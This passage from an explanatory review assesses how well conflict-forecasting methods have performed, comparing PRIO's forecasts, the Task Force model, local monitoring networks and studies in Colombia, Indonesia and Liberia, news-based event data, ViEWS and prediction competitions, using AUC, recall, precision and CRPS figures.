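They had tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2000 and forecasting 2007–2009, which gave an AUC of 0.937. PRIO's *Conflict Prediction* reports the recall and false alarm rates from that kind of test at two thresholds, and *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) reports the results of the real forecasts for 2010–2018.

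| Threshold | Recall in the earlier test | Recall in 2010–2018 | False alarm rate in the earlier test | False alarm rate in 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | nearly 70% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

Recall fell at both thresholds, by more than half at the higher one, but the false alarm rate fell by an even larger proportion. At the 50% threshold, recall divided by the false alarm rate rose from 21 in the test to 50 in the real forecasts, so a flag became more informative. We would expect this if the model ranked countries about as well as it had in the test but gave them probabilities that were too low. A model that predicts spreading peace will put fewer countries over any fixed threshold. King and Zeng had found the opposite error, probabilities that were too high, in the Task Force's early forecasts.

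Nygård and colleagues count the outbreak of conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the war in Sri Lanka among the forecasts' successes. The model also identified most of the minor conflicts that later grew into major ones, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. It often predicted correctly that a country would have a war, but not when. It did worst on wars that followed political upheaval, as in Libya and Syria. Nygård and colleagues are not surprised by this, because the model has no variable for upheaval.

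In their more technical evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) call the forecasts "meaningful and reasonably accurate", but have the same reservations. They report that the model was worse at predicting low-level conflict than major conflict and that it missed some broad regional shifts. Two of the three evaluators had helped to make the original forecasts, but the forecasts were fixed years before the outcomes, so nobody could adjust them to fit. This makes the exercise a stronger test than anything the Task Force published.

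### How much of the score comes from wars already under way?

PRIO's figures can't be compared directly with the Task Force's, because PRIO's researchers forecast whether a country would be in conflict in a given year, while the Task Force scored only onsets. Every further year of an old war therefore counted as another success for PRIO. If 15% of country-years had a conflict, as in 2009, PRIO's real forecasts had a precision of about 90% at the higher threshold and 78% at the lower one. The Task Force's model had a precision of 7% even in its best decade.

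In yearly data on instability, a model that predicts whether a country is unstable this year using only whether it was unstable last year reaches an AUC of 0.94. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, AUC is the average of recall and the share of stable cases predicted correctly. If the average episode lasts ten years, nine of those years follow another unstable year, so recall is 90%. If 98% of stable years follow another stable year, the average of the two is 0.94. The model uses no theory of conflict and would miss every new war.

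Knowing whether a country had an onset last year is almost no help in predicting whether it will have one this year. The correlation between the two is −0.01, where 0 means no relationship. This is to be expected, because a country whose crisis began last year is usually still in it and can't have a second onset yet.

PRIO's AUC of 0.937 is almost the same as the 0.94 from last year's state alone, but it was harder to achieve because PRIO was forecasting seven to nine years ahead, when many old wars would have ended. Some of the skill must therefore come from the slow-changing conditions in the model, which helped it forecast a new war in Burkina Faso. But the recall of nearly 70% "of all wars" counts both new wars and the continuation of old ones, so it can't be compared with the Task Force's 35%. PRIO failed to forecast the start of the wars in Libya and Syria, and the Task Force's model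 failed in the same places at the same time.

### Since 2014

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Task Force's model on onsets after 2014. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* list of works that cite the re-test runs to 2023. It includes new models of instability and studies of protest and climate, but no title refers to another test of the 2010 model. PRIO's evaluation extends to 2018, but its headline figures don't separate onsets from continuing wars.

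A further test would now be hard to run, because the public Polity data and the Task Force's list of instability episodes both end in 2018. The Center for Systemic Peace, which Marshall leads and which produces the Polity scores, received US government money through its work for the Task Force from 1994. That funding ended on 29 February 2020, after the political scientist Michael Ward, a Task Force consultant, had developed an algorithm to produce Polity scores automatically. The centre has since held back its updates until it finds new funding, partly because the government could use new hand-coded scores to check the automatic ones. A researcher could add 2015–2018 to the re-test, but at the previous decade's rate that would mean only about seven more onsets.

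It is less clear what became of the Task Force itself. In 2023 Marshall and Cole wrote about its research in the past tense, as work that had gone on "for over twenty years". They still described factionalism as the most powerful statistical precursor of instability, basing this on Task Force studies from 2005 and 2010.

Statistical country rankings continue elsewhere. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes a yearly ranking, produced at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, of more than 160 countries by their risk of a new mass killing. The latest edition covers 2025–26. The project treats the top 30 countries as high-risk and presents the ranking as a starting point for discussion and further analysis. Since new mass killings are even rarer than the Task Force's onsets, most of the 30 countries will not have one in any given year.

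Outside researchers have applied the Task Force's model to the United States, a use its sponsors had ruled out. Crosscheck looked into this in *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026), and found that the United States met the model's highest-risk criteria in 2020, but that academics had made this assessment and the CIA never scored the country. The Center for Systemic Peace had recoded American political competition as factional in 2016. It now gives the country a Polity score of 0 from 20 January 2025, down from +8 in 2021, and records the fall as an adverse regime change.

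This is weak evidence that the model worked. The same organisation coded both the warning sign and the event, and the event came about nine years after the warning, although the model forecasts only two years ahead. The size of the fall also depends heavily on a judgement that the president now has unlimited authority. A coder who disagreed would record a smaller fall, perhaps one below the six points that count as an adverse regime change. PRIO's model gave the United States about a 10% probability of conflict for each year since 2010, which was high for a Western country. Such a forecast is nearly impossible to check against one country's record.

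## Does close local monitoring predict violence better?

The structural models that missed Libya and Syria rated whole countries once a year. Watching smaller places more closely might help, because a national average hides the difference between a quiet capital and a violent border district. Local warnings are also easier to act on, since preventing a riot takes fewer people and less money than preventing a civil war.

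Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, tested this idea in Colombia and Indonesia, where they thought it had the best chance of working. Both countries have suffered decades of violence, but they are also wealthy enough, and have strong enough states and research communities, to keep good local records. The same six researchers published the journal version of the study as Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022).

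### The test in Colombia and Indonesia

In Colombia, the researchers studied 1,023 municipalities, averaging 37,000 residents each, during the war between the state, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. Their records of attacks and clashes came from 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests, who reported from remote areas and often acted as negotiators. In Indonesia, they studied 2,009 subdistricts, using incidents that coders had collected from 120 local newspapers and sorted by cause, such as religion, land or an election. They left out ordinary crime and domestic violence. They also added more than 350 other measurements for Colombia and more than 400 for Indonesia, including terrain, roads, crops, mines, rainfall, public spending and election results.

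They forecast violence one year ahead. For 2008 in Indonesia, the models used data up to 2007. The researchers then added a year of data and forecast 2009, and so on to 2014. For Colombia they forecast 1998 to 2005. They used four machine-learning methods:

- LASSO is a form of logistic regression that shrinks the effects of weak variables, most of them to zero.
- A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data.
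- Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree concentrates on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.
- A neural network combines the variables in layers.

The researchers averaged the four methods' forecasts, weighting each method according to its accuracy on the earlier data. They forecast three outcomes: any incident in the year, five or more incidents (a "hot spot"), and a sharp increase over the year before, defined as at least five more incidents in Indonesia and at least four more in Colombia. The sharp increase is the closest to an onset, because a hot spot may be a place where fighting has gone on for years. The table gives the results for the weighted average.

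| Outcome | Indonesia: how often | Indonesia: AUC | Colombia: how often | Colombia: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 53% | 0.814 | 36% | 0.851 |
| Five or more incidents | 13% | 0.935 | 8% | 0.916 |
| Sharp increase | 3.3% | 0.841 | 4.5% | 0.798 |

The AUCs for hot spots are very high. LASSO, the simplest method, came within about 0.01 of the average for hot spots and did slightly better than the average for sharp increases.

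The hot-spot forecasts were good enough to help a government decide where to station police. At the threshold that maximized accuracy, the models identified 61% of hot spots in Indonesia and 44% in Colombia. Based on the published rates, about 77% of the models' hot-spot predictions were correct in Indonesia and 63% in Colombia.

The forecasts of sharp increases were not usable in the same way, despite AUCs of around 0.8. The models caught only about 5% of the increases in each country at the threshold chosen by the same rule. A much lower threshold caught 96% of them in Indonesia and 91% in Colombia, but it flagged 69% of Indonesian subdistricts and 55% of Colombian municipalities. Only about one in 22 flagged subdistricts and one in 13 flagged municipalities had a sharp increase.

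### Where the accuracy came from

To find out which information mattered, Blattman and colleagues ran the models again with only part of the data. These are the AUCs:

| Information used | Hot spots, Indonesia | Hot spots, Colombia | Sharp increases, Indonesia | Sharp increases, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Detailed records of past violence only | 0.929 | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
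| Everything except past violence | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.778 |
| Unchanging traits only | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.768 |
| Changing measures only | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| Only whether the same outcome occurred last year | 0.808 | 0.748 | 0.527 | 0.521 |

Models that used only unchanging local traits predicted violence almost as well as models that used all the variables. Remoteness and rugged terrain were among the best predictors, and in Indonesia so were religion, ethnicity and the mix of industries, which were measured only once. None of these traits can help predict when violence will break out.

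The measures that did change from year to year performed worse, and even their scores probably reflect little ability to predict when violence would occur, because a measure such as population differs far more between subdistricts than from one year to the next.

Unchanging traits could forecast a sharp *increase* with an AUC of 0.84, probably because violent places have bigger swings. Suppose that incidents happen at random and that a town's underlying risk never changes. If the town averages 20 incidents a year, chance alone will produce a rise of five or more in about one year in four. If it averages one incident, such a rise will happen less than once in 500 years. A model based only on how violent each town usually is will therefore rank towns well by their risk of a sharp increase, even if it can't predict when the increase will come.

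The researchers checked this by subtracting each place's past average from its number of incidents, which removed the differences between places. They then used the models to forecast how far each year would be above or below normal for that place. The models explained about 1% of this variation in Indonesia and did slightly worse than a constant guess in Colombia. When the differences between places were left in, the same approach explained 65% of the variation in the number of incidents in Indonesia and 53% in Colombia.

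Detailed data therefore mostly captured slow-moving risk on a smaller scale. These models could predict which districts would be violent but not which years would be worse in a given district. The Task Force's model had the same limitation with countries.

Detailed records of violence still helped identify hot spots. In Indonesia, knowing only whether a subdistrict had been a hot spot in the previous two years gave an AUC of 0.854. Adding the total numbers of incidents, deaths and injuries and the property damage raised it to 0.925, and sorting the incidents by cause raised it only slightly further, to 0.933. A government without such records could do nearly as well with social and economic data, since excluding past violence from the models lowered the AUC for hot spots by only 0.02 to 0.04.

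A much simpler forecast also came close to the full models. The researchers built it from the average risk of the surrounding district or department, the population, and whether the outcome had occurred in the previous two years. It scored 0.914 for hot spots in Indonesia and 0.870 in Colombia. The full models needed days of computing and hundreds of variables to improve on those scores by 0.02 and 0.05, which the researchers call fairly modest returns.

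Shocks, such as natural disasters, unusual rainfall and swings in commodity prices, were the most disappointing variables. Economists have found that such shocks cause violence, and one of the six researchers, Oeindrila Dube, had co-written a study of commodity prices and conflict in Colombia. Yet adding shocks seldom improved the forecasts and sometimes made them worse. This doesn't refute the causal studies. A fall in the price of coffee might slightly raise the risk of violence in every coffee-growing town. Researchers can detect such an effect across hundreds of towns, but it would be too small to show which towns will have a violent year.

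### A forecast made before the survey

Newspapers and censuses miss much of what people in a village know about each other. For *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) collected this kind of information through surveys in 242 Liberian towns and villages. They interviewed about 20 residents and four local leaders in each place and turned the answers into 56 possible risk factors, such as whether people thought other tribes were violent. The leaders also reported whether any of seven kinds of violence had occurred in the past year, including murders, rapes, tribal clashes and trials by ordeal, in which suspects must survive a dangerous test such as eating poisonous bark. The researchers followed up every reported incident with in-depth interviews.

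Blair and colleagues built their models by using conditions in 2008 to predict violence in 2010. They then applied the models to conditions in 2010 and published their forecasts for 2012 in a conference paper before collecting the 2012 data. The Task Force's test on 1995–2004 lacked this safeguard. Blair and colleagues made a few minor changes afterwards and documented the effects.

Of the 242 places, 40 reported violence in 2012. The LASSO model, which had done best in trials on the earlier data, flagged 35 of them, a recall of 88%. But police following its warnings would have had to go to 192 places, or 79% of the sample, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 32 of the 40. Of the places the model flagged, 18% reported violence, compared with 16.5% of the whole sample. The researchers had deliberately chosen a low threshold because they judged a missed outbreak to be worse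 than a false alarm.

The AUC was 0.65 for this model and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the others. In the journal version, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2017) report AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, depending on how they defined violence. With only 40 violent places, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. Ordinary logistic regression had the highest AUC in the 2014 paper, but nobody would have picked it in advance, because it had done no better than guessing in the trials.

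Simply flagging the 42 places that reported violence in 2010 would have done about as well as the machine-learning models. This rule would have caught 15 of the 40 violent places in 2012, with 27 false alarms. Its precision of 36% is twice that of the LASSO model, but it would have missed 25 violent places. Its AUC is about 0.62, in the middle of the range for the machine-learning models.

The scores are well below those from Colombia and Indonesia, but this test was harder in at least one way. County officials had nominated the towns as prone to disputes, so the sample contained few of the obviously peaceful places that make ranking easy. The survey also provided far fewer cases to learn from.

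The LASSO model used five of the 56 risk factors, mostly concerning a town's size and ethnic relations. The strongest predictor was whether minority tribes were represented in the town's leadership. Surprisingly, towns that shared power had more violence, although Blair and colleagues warn that past conflict may have led to the power-sharing. Poverty and economic shocks were of little use as predictors, and shocks had also been of little use in Colombia and Indonesia. The researchers made true forecasts for only one year, so the test shows how well they could predict where violence would occur, but not whether they could predict when it would break out.

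### Is the timing unpredictable, or are the data too thin?

One explanation Blattman and colleagues offer for their failure to forecast timing is that the timing of violence is largely idiosyncratic. They cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke's phrase "war is in the error term", meaning that whatever finally sets off a war is the part that a model can't explain. Armed groups also react to what others expect. An insurgent group may attack a town because nobody thought it was in danger, and a government that correctly sees a high risk may prevent the predicted violence by sending soldiers.

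The other reading is that forecasters need longer and more frequent data, or data on different things. The best evidence for this is a test in which the researchers randomly split the places in each country into two halves, trained the models on all the years in one half and predicted violence in the other. The AUCs were about the same as before, but including the shocks now often improved the predictions. The researchers suggest that when the models forecast the future, their training data contained too few droughts and price crashes for them to learn the effects. If so, longer records would improve the forecasts. But this test was easier than real forecasting, because the models had been trained on data from elsewhere in the country in the same year, which may explain part of the improvement.

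The yearly forecasts give less support to the second reading. The Indonesian models had six years of data for their first forecast and twelve for their last, and the Colombian models went from six to fourteen, but accuracy did not clearly improve as the records grew. Even if longer records help, they take decades to build, and the relationships a model relies on may change in the meantime, as seems to have happened with the Task Force's model.

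This study couldn't test more frequent data. Bazzi and colleagues added up violence by year, partly because few of their other measurements were available more often. Annual totals would not show tension that builds over three weeks before a riot. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to annual data, which they say fall short of a workable early-warning system. Forecasters now work at much shorter intervals. For example, ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of political violence for every province in the world, covering the next six four-week periods.

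### People on the ground

Some of the most useful warning signs may never appear in a data set. Blattman and colleagues mention grievances and the breakdown of trust between communities. These are hard to measure, but a well-placed resident might notice them. Several organisations have therefore paid local people to watch and report.

The peace institute swisspeace ran one of the best-known local monitoring networks, called FAST, a German acronym for the early analysis of tensions and fact-finding. It began in the late 1990s as a pilot project for the Swiss foreign ministry. Local informants in countries at risk reported events, and analysts in Switzerland used the reports to track changes in tension, aiming to catch what international news agencies missed.

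FAST closed in 2008. Khittel and Pospisil (2010), in *Früherkennung von bewaffneten Konflikten?*, a comparison of early-warning systems, credit it with considerable success in building local expertise. But it was expensive, and its usefulness to aid agencies was doubtful because they plan over a longer period than an early warning covers. The agencies were also starting to assess conflicts in-house, and political quarrels finally ended the programme. Their account relies on a single interview, though other writers partly support it. Patrick Meier, who had worked on FAST, wrote on the blog iRevolutions that it ran out of funding. Schneider, Gleditsch and Carey (2010), in *Exploring the Past, Anticipating the Future*, mention its closure while discussing why early-warning projects end, and blame unrealistic expectations and changes in the host organisation's priorities.

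None of these explanations addresses how often FAST's warnings came true, but the Swiss development agency commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy adelphi. According to adelphi's short project summary, *Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation (SDC)*, the evaluators studied documents, surveyed and interviewed people, and held discussions with staff and donors to assess how different groups used FAST's products and how well the products performed. These methods can show whether officials found the reports helpful, but not the warnings' recall or precision, which would require listing the warnings and comparing them with what followed.

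The same gap affects CEWARN, the early-warning system of the Intergovernmental Authority on Development, a bloc of states in and around the Horn of Africa. Its field monitors have concentrated on cattle raids and other clashes between herding communities, often across borders. Local warning is easier for raids than for civil wars because raids are frequent and someone nearby may be able to intervene. In the same blog post, Meier was unsure whether CEWARN had done any better than FAST at showing that it had an effect. Without a score for either system, we can't tell whether local monitors saw violence coming earlier than the statistical models did. Khittel and Pospisil quote a 2006 assessment that early-warning systems had rarely foreseen anything beyond the obvious trends that regional experts could already identify.

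Such a network is hard to keep accurate and running. Meier describes Voix des Kivus, a project in eastern Congo in which the political scientists Peter van der Windt and Macartan Humphreys gave phones to three residents in each of 18 villages. The residents texted numerical codes for different kinds of incident, and sent a zero if nothing had happened, so that the researchers could tell a quiet period from a missing report. A field worker visited about every two weeks to check the reports with other villagers. The project received 4,783 messages in just over 16 months. When the researchers stopped paying residents $1.50 a week in phone credit, most of them stopped reporting, even though the project still covered the cost of their messages. The researchers also decided not to expand beyond 18 villages, because they feared that militias would notice.

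A correct warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* reports that organisations often activate their systems only when a crisis is imminent, and that warnings often go unheeded for lack of political will. In 2001, Colombia set up an early-warning system that collected and analysed its information inside the country. Khittel and Pospisil found that the government later added a control procedure, after which warnings were not guaranteed to reach the people in danger.

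## Do fast-moving events and news give earlier warning?

News costs less than a network of local informants and arrives far more often than annual data. News agencies report daily on almost every country, archives go back decades, and computers can turn the reports into monthly counts of threats, protests and killings. If trouble builds before a war, those counts should rise in time for someone to act.

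### From a news report to a six-month forecast

Suppose a news agency reports that police fired on protesters in a capital city on Tuesday. To turn this into event data, a coder records only the date, the place, who acted (the police, and so the government), what they did (used armed force) and to whom (protesters). Adding up such records gives, for example, the number of times a government used force against its opponents in a month.

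Researchers first coded events by hand, in the 1960s and 1970s. Automatic coding began in the 1990s, according to slides by Philip Schrodt, a political scientist who helped develop the main programs for it. From 2007 to 2011 the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a project to forecast crises from event data.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues, in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, a 2012 paper, describe a model that a team at Duke University built with DARPA money. A program coded news stories from more than 200 sources. The team then measured two kinds of event between governments and opposition groups in each month: high-intensity events, such as protests, fighting and killings, and low-intensity events, such as demands and threats. The model has roughly this form:

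ln(odds of civil war this month) = country's own baseline + effect of last month's events + effect of slow conditions

The slow conditions include income per person, regime type and the share of the population excluded from political power. Ward and colleagues estimated the model on data from 2001–2010 and tested it on 2011, when there were 286 country-months of civil war. Its AUC was 0.97. At a threshold of 50%, it correctly predicted 199 of the 286 (a recall of 70%) and produced 33 false alarms.

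Nearly all of those country-months belonged to wars that were already under way. Only five civil wars began in the test period, and these are the model's probabilities for them:

| Country | Month before onset | Month of onset | Month after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Senegal | 73% | 26% | 25% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Syria | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Libya | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

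The model used monthly news from Libya, yet its forecast was 0.4% both before and after the war began, probably because of the country baselines. Neither Libya nor Syria had a civil war in 2001–2010, so the model gave both a very low starting risk, and one month of alarming news was not enough to overcome it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the overall scores overstated the model's performance, and they used different models to forecast onsets in the wider project.

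Combining monthly risks also caused problems. The model put Nepal's risk at about a third in each month of 2012, but at 90% for the six months from October. Treating the monthly risks as independent would explain the jump, since at 32% a month the chance of six peaceful months in a row is 0.68⁶, or about 10%. But the risks aren't independent, because a model that is wrong about Nepal in October is probably wrong in March for the same reason. Nepal's civil war, which had ended in 2006, did not start again.

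Some of the same researchers also forecast a narrower outcome, "irregular leadership changes", in which a coup, rebellion or protest removes a leader outside the legal rules. They did this for the Task Force, which was known for its four-variable structural model but by 2014 was also paying for forecasts built on news. Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that in 2015 they issued new six-month forecasts every month, between five days and two weeks after the start of the period covered.

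*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) averaged the forecasts of several models, each built around a different theme. All were split-population models, which assume that some countries face no real risk. They estimate whether a country is at risk and, if so, how long it will probably go before its next irregular leadership change. For April to September 2014, the highest-ranked countries included Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand, where the army seized power on 22 May.

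The forecast for Thailand had been only about 9%, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). Beger and colleagues had 45 irregular changes to learn from, in up to 168 countries over 13 years, or about a 1% risk per country every six months. Thailand's forecast risk was therefore about nine times the base rate. But with fewer than two such events in an average half-year, one good forecast is little evidence of skill.

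Yemen's president resigned in January 2015 after Houthi rebels had taken control of the capital. Yemen had been near the top of the list for mid-2014, but it was not among the five riskiest countries in the forecasts for January to June 2015, which used data up to December. *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), a post-mortem by Predictive Heuristics, explains that the team had added data from the 1990s that year. This forced further changes to the models because the number of events in ICEWS varied so much over time.

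### What the counts leave out

Event counts reflect both how much happened and how much the press reported, and the two are hard to separate. Predictive Heuristics found that the total number of ICEWS events varies across countries even more than population or GDP does, which may be a sign of media bias. If an archive adds sources, the number of protests in the data rises even when the actual number does not. Researchers can divide protest counts by the total number of events, but this works only if coverage of protests grew at the same rate as coverage of everything else.

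Automatic coding makes its own mistakes. If three news agencies report one clash in different words, a program may count three clashes. It may also code an article marking the anniversary of a massacre as a new massacre. Human coders avoid most of these errors but are slower. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, note that even the earliest hand-coded data arrive at least a few weeks after the events, which uses up much of the lead time of a forecast made one to three months ahead.

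Missing events are a bigger problem than errors in the recorded ones. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, review studies of the problem and report that the locations and death counts in the data are accurate enough for monthly forecasts. The share of all violence that gets recorded is much harder to establish, because no complete list exists for comparison. Editors choose what is newsworthy, and reporters can't learn of some attacks. Data sets built from very similar sources often contain different events. Missing events are probably most harmful when a forecaster is looking for the first signs of trouble in a quiet country, since few foreign reporters are there to see them.

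### First outbreaks in peaceful countries

Mueller and Rauh used news without coding any events. They collected more than 4 million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and the news services BBC Monitor and LatinNews, and ran them through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Researchers don't specify the groups in advance, but name them afterwards. One of the 30 topics contains words such as "kill" and "terrorist", and another contains "export" and "tariff". Mueller and Rauh then calculated the share of each country's monthly coverage devoted to each topic, and smoothed these shares by including earlier months with declining weight.

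A random forest combined these numbers with three facts about a country's past: the time since its last month with any deaths from armed conflict, with at least 50, and with at least 500. For every month from February 2005 to August 2020, Mueller and Rauh re-estimated everything using only earlier data and forecast onsets in the month ahead. They scored the forecasts for all onsets and then separately for the "hard problem", outbreaks in countries with no such deaths for at least ten years. These are the AUCs:

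| Information used | All onsets | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| News topics only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Conflict history only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For all onsets, a model using three measures of past violence predicted better than one using 4 million news articles, and adding the articles to the history model did not help. Most onsets are relapses, so a model can rank countries very well from how recently people were killed there. A country with ten peaceful years behind it has no recent killings to predict from, and in these hard cases the history model did little better than guessing, while the news still helped. The 0.79 for the hard cases has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way because there are few of them.

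Part of the signal was a drop in ordinary news. Before hard cases, coverage of terrorism was almost twice as common as in other months, while coverage of trade, the economy and international relations fell. Someone choosing event types in advance would probably count attacks and protests and overlook the decline in articles about trade. Mueller and Rauh also tested variables like those in the Task Force's model, but these did not consistently improve the forecasts.

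The hard cases include some small events, since a single death counts as an onset. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the system that also forecasts "armed conflict", which has a higher threshold of at least one death per 2 million inhabitants in a month. This version counts a case as hard after five years of peace. Its AUC for hard cases over the next 12 months is about 0.85, but at a warning threshold that catches one in five hard onsets, only about one warning in five comes true. Across all onsets, the model can catch half with a precision of over 80%.

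Mueller and colleagues found no decline in accuracy between 2010 and the early 2020s, a period that includes the Arab uprisings. The Task Force's model became much less accurate over some of those years. Monthly re-estimation may explain part of the difference, because it lets a model adjust when the causes of conflict change. But Mueller's team has published forecasts only since July 2021, and the earlier scores come from tests on past data.

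Mueller and colleagues also publish forecasts from a model that uses only news. It is less accurate on average, but it reacts more strongly when the news changes because a country's peaceful record doesn't dampen its forecasts. They recommend it for spotting shocks in countries that nobody is worried about. The 2011 forecasts for Libya had the opposite weakness, with a baseline so low that the news could not change it.

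More news doesn't guarantee better onset forecasts. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, used monthly counts of 20 kinds of political event, including arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law, from more than 120 million articles, most of them from national media. Their model got a perfect AUC of 1 when first tested on the second half of 2023, but that period contained only one onset, in Mali, so the score meant only that Mali had ranked above the cases with no onset. When they repeated the test over about ten years, with more than 60 onsets, the AUC fell to 0.68 for forecasts three months ahead and 0.61 for six months.

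The same approach did far better at forecasting serious US State Department travel warnings, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Travel warnings cover epidemics, crime and natural disasters as well as violence, and a large share of the new ones came in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials also issue them in response to trouble that has often already reached the news, which should make them easier to predict than the trouble itself.

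### Forecasting changes in the number of deaths

The most ambitious public system is ViEWS, which has published forecasts every month since June 2018. Its founding article, *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019), describes forecasts for each of the next 36 months, at first only for Africa. They cover whole countries and grid cells about 55 kilometres across. Each forecast gives the probability of fighting between a state and rebels, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.

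ViEWS averages 24 models for countries and 30 for grid cells. Some use only one theme, such as the economy, political institutions or recent protests, and others combine several. The team estimated each model in three ways, including the step-by-step simulation from PRIO's long-range forecasts. About 15% of the violent events in the underlying data have no precise location. The team fills these in by drawing likely places from the known locations of other events in the same conflict at around the same time.

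Hegre and colleagues tested the system on 2015–2017. A forecast of state-based conflict that used only the share of past months in which a country had been at war scored an AUC of 0.824. Adding the country's recent record of violence raised this to 0.944, and the full system reached 0.956. Most of the accuracy therefore came from past violence, as in the other tests that include continuing wars. At country level, the AUC was about 0.98 for the first half-year of a forecast and about 0.95 beyond the first year. The AUC for grid cells hardly fell, probably because conflict in Africa stayed in much the same places. In October 2018, the system flagged "new conflicts" in Southern Cameroon and Northern Mozambique, where attacks had been killing people since the previous year.

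The ViEWS team held a competition to test whether anyone could forecast more than the persistence of conflict. Contestants had until September 2020 to predict how the number of deaths would *change* in each country and grid cell of Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. The simplest entry predicts no change. This is very hard to beat, because most places have no deaths in one month and none in the next, and a model that predicts change is penalized whenever none occurs.

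Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can ...*, report that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that the average of all entries was significantly better than the typical entry. They still expect accuracy to have a limit. Mittermaier and colleagues read the published results less favourably, as evidence that forecasts of a single number often struggle to beat simple rules on the usual measures.

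Mueller and colleagues forecast deaths per inhabitant over the next three months and compared their errors with those of a no-change forecast, which repeats the average of the previous three months. Their error was about half as large as the no-change forecast's in country-months that turned out to have moderate violence, and 11% smaller in the most violent ones. Where there was little or no violence, it was almost four times as large, though tiny in absolute terms. This breakdown sorts cases by what happened afterwards, which a forecaster can't do in advance and which favours a model that leans towards predicting violence. Their overall gain over the no-change forecast across the full sample is a more reliable result.

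Language models can use the full text of news reports, most of which topic shares and event counts discard. Croicu and von der Maase trained two language models on news about the 25 most heavily covered pairs of armed opponents, such as a government and a rebel group. They report that these models forecast escalation and de-escalation better than models using conflict history. These wars had plenty of coverage and a long record of fighting, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would forecast first outbreaks.

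### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A forecast of "10 deaths" may mean that a place will almost certainly have about 10, or that it will probably have none but could have 500. The organisers therefore asked for probability distributions in a second competition. Thirteen teams with 23 models forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began (PRIO, 2024).

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the actual number, then

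CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says that a place will certainly have no deaths. The score is 0 if that is right and 10 if 10 people die. Another forecaster gives an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of 10. That forecast scores 0.4 in a quiet month (0.2² × 10) and 6.4 in a month with 10 deaths (0.8² × 10). The hedge costs 0.4 when nothing happens and saves 3.6 when something does, so it pays only if more than one month in ten is violent. In the training data for the competition's grid, fewer than one cell-month in 250 was violent. Forecasting zero everywhere is therefore a strong entry, though useless as a warning.

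According to PRIO (2025), one of the organisers' own simple benchmarks was leading at both country and grid level by February 2025. The benchmark, "Conflictology", takes the deaths recorded in a place in each month of a recent year and treats the 12 figures as equally likely outcomes for the month being forecast. It uses no news, theory or statistical fitting.

Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models had ranked first among the contributions at grid level. That ranking compares only the contestants, so Conflictology may have stayed ahead of them all. One of their models estimates the chance that any deaths occur in a cell, and another, trained only on violent cases, estimates how many there would be. Each forecast is a sample of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of violence is 3%, 30 of them come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros.

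In tests on 2018 to 2023, this system had a better CRPS than every benchmark in every year, but its margin over the best benchmark ranged from 10% in 2018 to less than 1% in 2021 and 2022. To judge whether these margins matter, the researchers compared them with simulated forecasts of known quality. The average gain was roughly equivalent to putting three or four more of every hundred violent cases in the right place, or somewhat more if the forecast death counts are also noisy.

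The gains of Mittermaier and colleagues' system over the benchmarks came from countries with violence. In peaceful countries the benchmarks did better because they forecast exactly zero deaths, while the system always leaves a small chance of some. The system was better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its sampled outcomes were zeros, but a significant number of people were killed.

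### An invasion that observers saw coming

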